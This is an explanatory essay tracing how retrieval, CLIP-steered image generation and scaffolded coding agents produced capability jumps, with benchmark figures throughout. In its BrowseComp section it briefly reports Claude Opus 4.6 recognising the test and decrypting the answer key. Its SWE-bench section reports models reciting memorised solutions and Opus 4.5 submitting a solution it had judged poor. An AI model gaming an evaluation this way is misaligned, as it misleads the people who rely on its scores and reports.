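REALM and RAG were small models that searched a single encyclopedia. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's RETRO, which searched a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. RETRO retrieved similar text again for every 64 tokens it processed. On the Pile, a varied collection of text used to test how well models predict what comes next, it performed comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two of the largest models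 of the time, with about 25 times fewer parameters.

That figure probably overstates the benefit. The three models had different training data, and when Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with their own models without retrieval, they estimated that its gain was worth about ten times the parameters. Some of the test text was also in the database, so RETRO could copy it. But RETRO still beat the models without retrieval at every size on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after they had collected the database, so copying does not explain the whole gain. The cleanest comparison is again Natural Questions, where a model with 7 billion parameters scored 30.4 without retrieval and one of nearly the same size scored 45.5 with it.

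Retrieval did not help RETRO on mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, perhaps because similar passages contain little that is useful for either. This fits the view in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) that such systems move knowledge out of the parameters and into an external store. The model must still determine how to use that knowledge.

WebGPT, which OpenAI published the same month as RETRO, let the model decide what to look up. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected GPT-3 to Microsoft's Bing search engine, and said they were combining existing ingredients rather than improving them. The model saw a page as text and replied with commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it had enough quotations, it wrote an answer from them. GPT-3 had never seen these commands and could not use the browser without further training, so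 they trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser.

Human judges preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. But that model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best. This selection accounts for much of its success, since 68% of the time judges preferred its answers to those of a version that wrote only one per question. A test on trivia questions better isolates the effect of browsing. GPT-3 scored 58.7% alone and 69.5% when it could read the output of a WebGPT model that answered only once.

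### The same search tool with different models

In 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. A typical question gives several vague clues about a person or event, and no single search is likely to find the answer. According to *BrowseMaster* (2025), GPT-4o scored close to zero without web access.

Adding search did not necessarily help. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) tested research products from Anthropic and Google on 60 of the questions, and neither answered any correctly. OpenAI's own product, Deep Research, used a model trained by reinforcement learning to search over many steps. On the full set of questions, it scored between about 10% and 51.5%, depending on how much computation it used.

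These products used different search engines as well as different models. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in search engines in *BrowseComp-Plus*, which gives every model the same search tool, the same 100,195 documents and 830 of the original questions.

| Model | Searches per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 35.4% |
| o3 | 24.0 | 63.5% |
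| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 70.1% |

With all the relevant documents in the prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose to 93.5% and Qwen3-32B's to 83.3%. Qwen3-32B could therefore use the evidence nearly as well as GPT-4.1, but it seldom found that evidence on its own.

Searching more explains part of the difference. Raising the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased its searches from 2 to 24 per question and its score from 13.4% to 34.6%. Yet o3 scored 63.5% with about the same number of searches, so the quality of the searches must matter too. Model size seems less important. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes a model with 4 billion parameters, trained specifically for this kind of research, that matched general models nearly 100 times larger across ten benchmarks.

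Scores on BrowseComp have since risen quickly. *SearchArt* (2026) lists 65.8% for GPT-5.2 and 84.4% for GPT-5.5. By October 2026 the top entry on Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, was GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, with GPT-6 Astra second.

Some of this rise may not reflect better searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp questions have leaked onto the public web, and that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the test and decrypted its answer key. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 800 new questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of them correctly with search, while Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists its score on the original questions as 84.3%.

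Leaked answers are only one possible reason for that gap. Wang and colleagues also discarded any new question that all six of their test models could answer, and about 12% of the questions they checked by hand had some flaw. People with a web browser and two hours per question solved only 22%. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9.0% without search, so retrieval added 37 points to a strong model's score on fresh facts.

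### When retrieval makes answers worse

Irrelevant passages can mislead a model. RETRO improved as it read more passages, up to about 40 for the largest version, and then got worse. In *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of questions correctly from memory but only 7.6% with web search switched on. They suggest that the model had trouble weighing what it found against what it had already learned.

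The way the researchers chose the questions probably exaggerates the drop. As they wrote each question, they tried it on GPT-4o and DeepSeek with search enabled, and made it harder if both found the answer easily. This removed many questions that search would have helped DeepSeek answer. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 42.9% on the same set, so many of them could still be answered by searching.

A single search also helps less when a question needs several steps. *MedBrowseComp* (2025) found that simple retrieval added less with each extra step in a medical question. OpenAI's o3 scored 19 out of 50 with ordinary search and 25.5 when it could search repeatedly.

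### Do long context windows replace retrieval?

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Early models could hold a few pages, and many recent ones can hold several books. For a small collection, skipping the search and giving the model everything may well work. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% with all the relevant documents in its prompt, which shows that it could use a lot of text at once, but someone had already picked out those documents. The full BrowseComp-Plus collection contains about 520 million words, so a window of a million tokens would hold less than 1% of it, and the web is far larger.

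Models can also search well with a fairly small context window. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 69.0% on BrowseComp for a model that worked for up to 1,000 steps, clearing its accumulated text whenever that text exceeded 72,000 tokens. So far, longer windows seem to affect how much a model can read after a search more than whether it needs to search.

### How foreseeable it was

REALM and RAG came from rival companies three months apart and used the same formula. RAG's paper cites REALM, so the two were not fully independent, but three months is a short time to copy an idea and build on it. Other groups built similar systems at around the same time. A system called kNN-LM joined a language model to a store of similar text in 2019, and Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 wrote its own internet queries before WebGPT appeared.

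The gain on factual questions was also the stated aim. Guu and colleagues argued that storing more facts in a network's parameters required ever larger networks, and they built REALM to avoid this. This is good evidence that researchers expected retrieval to help, though a dated forecast of how much it would help would be stronger evidence.

The later jump in many-step research was harder to foresee. WebGPT could already search, follow links and collect quotations in 2021, but it took until 2025 for a system with similar abilities to answer half of the questions in the BrowseComp benchmark. The missing component was a model trained to reason through a long search, and the first of these reached the public in late 2024, only a few months before that result. Someone testing search tools on the models of 2023 would have had little reason to expect this jump.

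## Image generation steered by CLIP: outsiders joining released models

On 5 January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of neural networks that measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. Within two weeks Ryan Murdock, whom Digital Trends describes as a 23-year-old student of cognitive neuroscience, had joined it to an image generator from Google. The resulting program, Big Sleep, drew pictures from written descriptions. Murdock had no part in building either CLIP or the generator, whereas AlphaGo and RAG came from large companies whose own researchers had developed some of the components.

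### How the loop works

CLIP turns pictures and texts into vectors of the same length, much as a retrieval system does with questions and passages. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text. Each training step takes 32,768 of these pairs and adjusts the networks to turn each picture's vector toward the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. CLIP measures how well two vectors agree by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

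An image generator works in the other direction, turning a vector into a picture. Google's BigGAN, from 2018, is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. During training, one network produces pictures while a second learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. BigGAN learned from photographs in 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds. A user could choose a category and a random vector, but could not describe a picture in words.

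Colton, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Search Engines*, a paper that Murdock co-wrote, set out how Big Sleep joins the two:

1. Pick a random vector z.
2. Use the generator to turn z into a picture, G(z).
3. Use CLIP to turn the picture and the user's text into vectors, and calculate their similarity.
4. Calculate how a small change to each number in z would affect the similarity, and shift z in the direction that raises it.
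5. Repeat from step 2 until the user is satisfied or the picture stops improving.

In symbols, each round replaces z with

z + η·∇cos(f(G(z)), g(t)),

where t is the text, f and g are CLIP's image and text networks, ∇ stands for the list of effects calculated in step 4, and η sets the size of the shift.

Suppose the text's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the first random picture's is (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. After some rounds, the picture's vector might be (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.6, and later (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.96.

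Only z changes, so neither released network needs retraining. Step 4 uses backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which requires access to their parameters. Someone who could see only CLIP's scores would have to try random changes to z and keep those that helped. Colton and colleagues mention unpublished trials of such a search, which took up to three times as long and gave much worse pictures. OpenAI's decision to release the networks themselves therefore probably mattered.

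The loop also needed adjusting, because scoring the whole picture at once did not work. Big Sleep instead averaged CLIP's scores over 128 random crops, and with that change it usually settled on a picture within 200 rounds.

### From Big Sleep to VQGAN-CLIP

*Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's history of the art scene that grew up around CLIP, reports that Murdock and the artist Mario Klingemann, among others, were using CLIP to steer image generators within a day of its release. Twitter's post numbers encode the time of posting, so some of what followed can be dated exactly.

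| Date | Step | Time since CLIP's release |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2021 | Murdock announces Big Sleep | 13 days |
| 6 March 2021 | Murdock reports working on CLIP with VQGAN | 60 days |
| April 2021 | Katherine Crowson's VQGAN-CLIP is public | 3 months |
| By November 2021 | Crowson steers diffusion models with CLIP | Under 11 months |
| December 2021 | OpenAI publishes GLIDE | 11 months |
| April 2022 | OpenAI publishes DALL·E 2 | 15 months |
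| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, is public | 19 months |

Researchers in Heidelberg described VQGAN, an image generator, on 17 December 2020. Accounts differ on who first joined it to CLIP. Stochastic Labs' *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)* credits Murdock. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) credit Crowson with the idea but acknowledge that Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time without releasing it. Both people worked outside the laboratories that made VQGAN and CLIP, and they reached the same combination within a few months.

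Once people knew the method, they could add a new generator quickly. OpenAI later released the part of its DALL·E system that turns codes into pictures, and according to ML Berkeley, Murdock was posting images made with it and CLIP within eight hours.

The work was public and very cheap. Murdock, Crowson and others shared their programs as notebooks that ran in a web browser on Google's computers, and a package on GitHub reduced Big Sleep to a one-line command. VQGAN-CLIP needed less than 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a free Google account could provide. OpenAI had already done the part that needed the most computation. Its paper *CLIP* reports that training the best CLIP model took two weeks on 256 graphics processors, or about 86,000 processor-hours.

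Joining CLIP to BigGAN was a large capability jump for everyone outside OpenAI, but it did not improve on the best systems in the world. On the same day as CLIP, OpenAI had announced DALL·E, a 12-billion-parameter network trained to draw pictures from text. Its results were more precise than those of Murdock's Big Sleep, but OpenAI had not released it. Together, BigGAN and CLIP could attempt to draw almost any description, which neither could do alone. Extra training compute or data cannot explain this gain, because joining the models used none.

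### How good the pictures were

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts, from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 over twelve prompts. An independent imitation of DALL·E called minDALL-E averaged 2.7, and two versions of a small GLIDE model from OpenAI averaged 2.3 and 3.3. Crowson and colleagues gave the other models an advantage by showing the best of five attempts from each, but only the first from VQGAN-CLIP.

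The result is impressive for a system that needed no training of its own, but it does not show that VQGAN-CLIP beat the best models of the time. OpenAI had refused access to the full DALL·E and GLIDE, and it had trained the small GLIDE on a dataset from which it had removed pictures of people as a precaution against misuse. Crowson and colleagues chose the prompts themselves, and many of their examples asked for paintings or drawings, where distorted shapes matter less than in photographs.

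Colton and colleagues were harsher judges of Big Sleep. They generated 25 pictures for each of 50 prompts and 50 pairs of a prompt and a target image, and counted the share they would be willing to show people:

- About 20% passed when the prompt asked for a subject in a well-known artist's style.
- About 5% passed when it described an imaginary scene. The share reached 25% for "A church in a desert" and was zero for "A palace with no windows".
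- About 2% passed when the picture had to resemble a target image as well as match a text.

Most failed pictures were incoherent or did not match the prompt. Many pictures also kept traces of a dog or a bird, because a random starting point in BigGAN usually produces one. OpenAI had found that CLIP was only slightly better than chance at counting objects, so it could give a generator little help with a prompt for five apples.

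Users got better pictures from the same two networks by changing the prompt. In the spring of 2021 someone found that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to a video game engine, made the output look much more realistic, presumably because CLIP had learned from captioned game images. Nobody noticed this for several months, so the first results were worse than what the combination could produce.

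### Why models trained for the purpose overtook it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Crowson steered this process by using CLIP's score to adjust the picture at each step. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared an improved version of this method with an alternative that does not use CLIP.

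They trained a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters on pictures with captions, sometimes leaving the caption blank. It could then predict the noise in a picture x either with a caption c or without one. The alternative, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε(x) + s·[ε(x,c) − ε(x)],

where ε(x) is the prediction without the caption, ε(x,c) the prediction with it, and s the strength of the guidance. If the model predicts noise of 0.2 at some point without the caption and 0.3 with it, then a strength of 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5.

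People compared pictures from each method in pairs, and Nichol and colleagues converted their choices into Elo ratings:

| Guidance | Photorealism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89 | −106 |
| CLIP | −73 | 29 |
| Classifier-free | 83 | 111 |

CLIP made the pictures match their captions much better but hardly more realistic. The ratings imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for matching the caption. Nichol and colleagues had even given CLIP an advantage by training a new version on noisy pictures, which the public version's training had not included.

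By CLIP's own scores, however, pictures made with CLIP guidance matched their captions better than those made with classifier-free guidance. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding pictures that raised CLIP's score without looking right to a person, and the human ratings support this. The weakness is inherent in the loop, because searching for the highest score also turns up pictures that CLIP scores highly by mistake.

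In the tests by Crowson and colleagues, the small GLIDE scored higher with CLIP guidance (3.3) than with classifier-free guidance (2.3). The prompts and judges were different, but a plausible reason is that the small model had learned less about matching pictures to text, so CLIP guidance helped it more. If so, the combination was most useful while good purpose-built models were scarce.

The trained models also needed less processor time per picture. On the same type of graphics processor, VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per picture, minDALL-E 16 and the small GLIDE 10. Training took about 800 processor-hours for minDALL-E and about 19,000 for the small GLIDE. With training included, minDALL-E uses less total processor time than VQGAN-CLIP after roughly 16,000 pictures, and the small GLIDE does after roughly 385,000. By early 2022 people had used VQGAN-CLIP more than 10 million times on commercial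 websites. The combination therefore saved computing when people were trying out the idea, but used more than a trained model would have when supplying a mass audience.

Two later systems still used CLIP, but their developers trained a generator to work from its vectors, so they no longer needed a slow search for every picture. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes DALL·E 2, in which one network predicts the CLIP vector of a suitable picture from the caption, and a diffusion model draws a picture from that vector. Human judges found its pictures about as realistic as GLIDE's and slightly worse at matching captions, but more varied. Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text network to process prompts. It removed noise from a compressed form of the picture, which reduced the computation enough for it to run on a home computer.

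### Whether OpenAI expected this use

OpenAI presented CLIP as a tool for classifying images. Its release notes describe sorting photographs by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The model card, on Hugging Face's *clip vit base patch32* page, names AI researchers as the main intended users and puts any deployed use out of scope. In their discussion of broader impacts, Radford and colleagues mention image search and then predict, correctly but without naming any, "novel applications that are hard for us to envision today".

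OpenAI had come closer to the idea in *DALL·E* (2021), published the same day, which explains that DALL·E produced 512 pictures for each caption and CLIP picked the best 32. It calls this a kind of "language-guided search" and cites earlier work that used networks trained on pictures and text to guide image generation. Murdock's loop went further by using CLIP's score to improve a picture rather than to choose among finished ones. Google's DeepDream had already done something similar in 2015, repeatedly altering pictures to increase an image classifier's response, and Murdock named Big Sleep partly after it.

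Someone who knew this earlier work could have predicted in January 2021 that people would steer generators with CLIP, and several people tried it almost at once. The quality of the results was harder to predict. Colton and colleagues were surprised that BigGAN, trained on photographs of things like hamburgers and dogs, could produce a fitting picture for "The inside of a black hole". The release documents contain no forecast of such results.

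By the end of the year, OpenAI was testing for such combinations. Before releasing the small GLIDE, Nichol and colleagues ran it in Crowson's public program for steering diffusion models with CLIP, because a model that is safe alone may become unsafe when combined with others. The small GLIDE produced no recognisable people in their tests when used alone. With CLIP, which had been trained on unfiltered pictures, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. An older public diffusion model combined with CLIP made pictures of roughly the same quality, so releasing the small GLIDE added little to what people could already make.

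## Language models with tools and scaffolds: from chat to agents

WebGPT's loop of writing a command and reading the result also works for editing files and running programs. A language model that does this over many steps towards a goal is an agent, and the program that carries out its commands is the scaffold. In 2023 the best system fixed 2% of the software bugs in a test called SWE-bench. By June 2026 agents were fixing about 95% in a cleaned-up version of the test, using a loop that had hardly changed. Many agents failed in between, including some that had all the parts of the later successful ones.

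### One turn of the loop

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called nthroot_mod. If a user enters 289, 5 and 17, it should list every x for which x⁵ leaves the same remainder as 289 on division by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is zero and x = 0 is an answer. A user reported that the function missed it. An agent could fix the bug like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a list of commands and an instruction to write one command at a time.
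2. The model writes a short plan and a command, such as a search for "nthroot_mod".
3. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, a list of files and line numbers, to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes a command to open the right file. The scaffold adds the relevant lines.
5. The model writes replacements for a few of those lines, so that the function includes 0 when it should. The scaffold changes the file.
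6. The model runs the function on the reported example. If 0 is still missing, that output goes into the text too, and the model tries something else.
7. The loop stops when the model writes a command to submit its work, or when it has used up its budget.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one turn, and the later steps repeat the pattern. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe a turn with three equations, which in simplified form are

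aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ.

Here hₜ is the text so far, π the model, aₜ the action it writes, E the computer and oₜ the output. The plus signs mean appending text. The model's parameters stay fixed, so any information it gathers about the bug has to be in h.

The model processes all of h again at every turn, which makes long tasks expensive. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that token use grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 50 turns produce 100,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.6 million.

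### From single tools to AutoGPT

In May 2022 the Israeli company AI21 Labs described MRKL, a design that passes each question to a suitable specialist program, such as a calculator or a database. That October, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. ReAct combined written reasoning, which other researchers had already shown helps models solve more problems, with acting in a loop, which WebGPT had been doing since 2021.

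Toolformer, from Meta in February 2023, trained a model to call tools while generating text. The model suggested where in ordinary text a call might help, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. According to Davidson and colleagues, this extra training took about 0.1% of the compute of the original training. With a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools, a model with 6.7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain on those tests at more than 20, meaning that the same improvement without tools would take more than 20 times the training compute.

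By early 2023, single tool calls brought large gains, but long chains of them did not. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT. A user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 split it into sub-tasks, searched the web, saved notes and files, and chose its next step. The program combined a capable model with a loop, tools and a memory, and it quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. But it seldom finished anything substantial. Users found that it repeated steps, strayed from the goal or ran up costs without making progress.

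One likely reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step has a probability p of avoiding a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. The chance of success is p⁵⁰:

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Real steps are not independent, and a good agent can repair some of its mistakes. Still, the calculation shows how a modest improvement in the model could make a useless loop useful without any change to the scaffold.

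AutoGPT also could fit little of its history in the model's context window. The standard version of GPT-4 then accepted about 8,000 tokens, which four turns of 2,000 tokens would fill. A year later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported that a window of that size was too small for fixing bugs and used models that accepted 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Finally, people often gave AutoGPT open-ended goals, such as building a business, where no error message or failed test would reveal a mistake. These explanations are inferences from what later agents needed, and they don't show how much each problem contributed.

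### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to measure such systems on realistic work. It contains 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 popular Python projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. A system receives a report and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and must write its own change. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the other relevant tests still pass.

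In their first systems, a BM25 search picked out files that shared words with the report, and the model wrote a fix in one attempt, with no loop. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Poor retrieval only partly explains the low score, because Claude 2 still solved just 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the human programmers had changed. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search found 51% of the right files on average instead of 30%, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%.

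In May 2024 Yang and colleagues put GPT-4 Turbo in a ReAct loop with commands that they had designed for language models. Their system, SWE-agent, solved 12.47% of the full test, against 1.31% for the same model with retrieval. They also tried a plain Linux command line on a subset of 300 more self-contained bugs, which separates the effect of the loop from that of the special commands:

| System, using GPT-4 Turbo | Solved | Cost per solved bug |
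|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and a single answer | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a plain command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The loop quadrupled the score, and the special commands added another seven points. Some of the first gain may come from extra computation, since the loop cost eleven times as much as retrieval. The special commands raised the cost only slightly. Yang and colleagues report a larger improvement of 10.7 points over the plain command line, but they compare SWE-agent with a version that received no worked example. Adding an example raised the plain command line's score from 7.3% to 11.0%.

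SWE-agent's commands compensate for specific weaknesses. Its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Its editing command replaces a range of lines, checks the syntax, and rejects the edit with an explanation if the result is not valid code. Removing or altering these features lowered the score from 18.0%:

- Without the editing command, it was 10.3%.
- With whole files on display instead of 100 lines, it was 12.7%.
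- With the full history instead of one-line summaries of older results, it was 15.0%.
- Without the search commands, it was 15.7%.
- With a search command that showed matches one by one, as many text editors do, it was 12.0%.

With 300 bugs, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but the larger drops are probably real. The last drop is the most surprising, because adding a search tool that helps human programmers made the combination worse than having no search tool. The agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or room in its context window.

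Claude 3 Opus's results are another reason not to judge parts in isolation. With retrieval, it solved nearly three times as many problems on the full test as GPT-4 Turbo, but in SWE-agent it solved fewer, 10.5% against 12.5%. Yang and colleagues had tuned SWE-agent's commands on GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain the reversal.

Almost everything in SWE-agent existed beforehand. The command line is decades old, ReAct dates from 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, so SWE-agent appeared about six months after its newest component. Other groups built similar systems in the same year. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists several, including AutoCodeRover, which gave the model tools for finding particular classes and functions, and Agentless, which replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair. Agentless performed competitively with the agents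 of its time.

### How the test came to be nearly solved

Some SWE-bench problems were unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good solutions. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that experienced programmers had checked. Scores on it rose quickly. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects Anthropic's own results, from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In June, R&D World (2026) listed 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

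Some of that last gain probably reflects memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One is the SymPy problem, whose tests also check for two other bugs that the description never mentions, so a correct repair of the reported bug can fail. If no model could pass these 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Mythos 5's score of 95.5% leaves only about 22 failures in the whole test, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82.

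A model could pass some of these problems by guessing what the hidden tests require. More worryingly, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which are public and had evidently entered the training data. On one problem, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled which software version had introduced it. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

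Memorised answers cannot plausibly explain most of the rise from 2% to 95%, and agents have also improved on newer tests. R&D World lists a score of 80.3% for Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that OpenAI considers less contaminated. High scores on SWE-bench Verified are a narrower achievement than they sound, though. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that programmers expected 91% of the problems to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked project maintainers to review fixes for 95 of the problems without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers judged many of the fixes that passed the tests not good enough to accept.

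### The scaffold's share and the model's

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so isolating the effect of one requires keeping the other fixed. Brand and Denain collected several scores for the same model in different scaffolds. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* does this for newer models, apparently with SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler related scaffold. Vaughan's *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026) covers a test of command-line tasks.

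| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's scaffold) | 57.6% (Agentless) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 43.0% (mini-SWE-agent) | 50.5% (SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.2% (mini-SWE-agent) | 51.6% (SWE-agent) |
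| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 81.8% (ForgeCode) |

The first two rows show that the loop was still unreliable for some models. GPT-4o did better with a fixed sequence of steps than when it chose its own. DeepSeek's developers reported the higher figure for R1-0528. Brand and Denain obtained the lower one with an agent loop, and found that some models often failed to call the tools at all, which ended the attempt.

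Brand and Denain's conclusion that the scaffold matters as much as the model may be right for models released around the same time, but it does not explain the progress since 2023. The best evidence comes from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives every model only a command line. With it, GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, scored 59.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, reached 33.2% on the same test with the better of its two scaffolds. Choosing the better scaffold therefore did not close the gap between the two generations. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the mini-SWE-agent leaderboard uses one prompt for all models, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out what a scaffold tailored to each model could add.

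METR (2026) tested whether the companies' own elaborate scaffolds add much. It compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and in Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers. It ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and in METR's own Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

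Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. Some mistakes came from a mismatch between the products and the test. Codex is designed for a programmer to check in from time to time, and GPT-5 often ended its work by offering further help, although the test had no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan and submitted it anyway. METR also suspects that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, might do better than GPT-5 in that product.

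The same model gained 24 points on Terminal-Bench by moving from Claude Code to ForgeCode, which seems to contradict METR's result. Part of that gain may not come from the scaffold. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that changing only the computing resources available to the agent moved Terminal-Bench scores by six points. Developers who compete on a public leaderboard can also tune a scaffold to its tasks, a risk Epoch AI raises about customised scaffolds in general. METR compared general-purpose scaffolds on tasks they had not been tuned for. A specialised scaffold could therefore bring a large gain on the test it was tuned for, while switching between good general-purpose ones brings almost none.

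Comparisons between different models cannot show how much the scaffold contributes. In October 2026, Morph (2026) listed top scores on SWE-bench Pro of 61.5% with a standard scaffold and 89.9% as reported by developers, but the two figures are for different models. Scores in Epoch AI's own tests rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, but it changed the test environments and raised the token limits at the same time.

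Epoch AI finds that scaffolds have the greatest effect on weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. A plausible reason is that developers now train models to use tools, so newer models can search and edit through a plain command line without the help GPT-4 Turbo needed. Developers similarly trained later image generators to do what CLIP's first users had done with a loop.

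If so, the models changed in at least three ways before agents became reliable. They could take in far more text, they learned to issue commands in the right form, and they made fewer mistakes per step or recovered from more of them. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at greater length, which probably helped with the last of these. The loop from 2022 was necessary, because a model without one cannot run a test and respond to the outcome, but the timing of the jump depended mainly on the models.

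### When more agents help

Once one agent works, an obvious next step is to combine several. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They gave the single agents and the teams the same tools, prompts and total computation. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program merged their results. In others the agents exchanged messages, or a central agent assigned the work and checked it.

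Teams of agents scored from 80.8% higher to 70.0% lower than a single agent. These percentages are relative, so a gain of 80.8% would turn a score of 30% into 54%. The largest gain came in financial analysis with a central coordinator, where agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts in parallel. For browsing the web, a team that exchanged messages gained 9.2%. In a planning task based on a game, where each step depends on the ones before it, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

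Kim and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is that splitting a fixed token budget leaves each agent with fewer tokens, and agents lose details when they compress what they know into messages. The second is that mistakes spread. By their measure, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limited this to 4.4 times by checking results before merging them.

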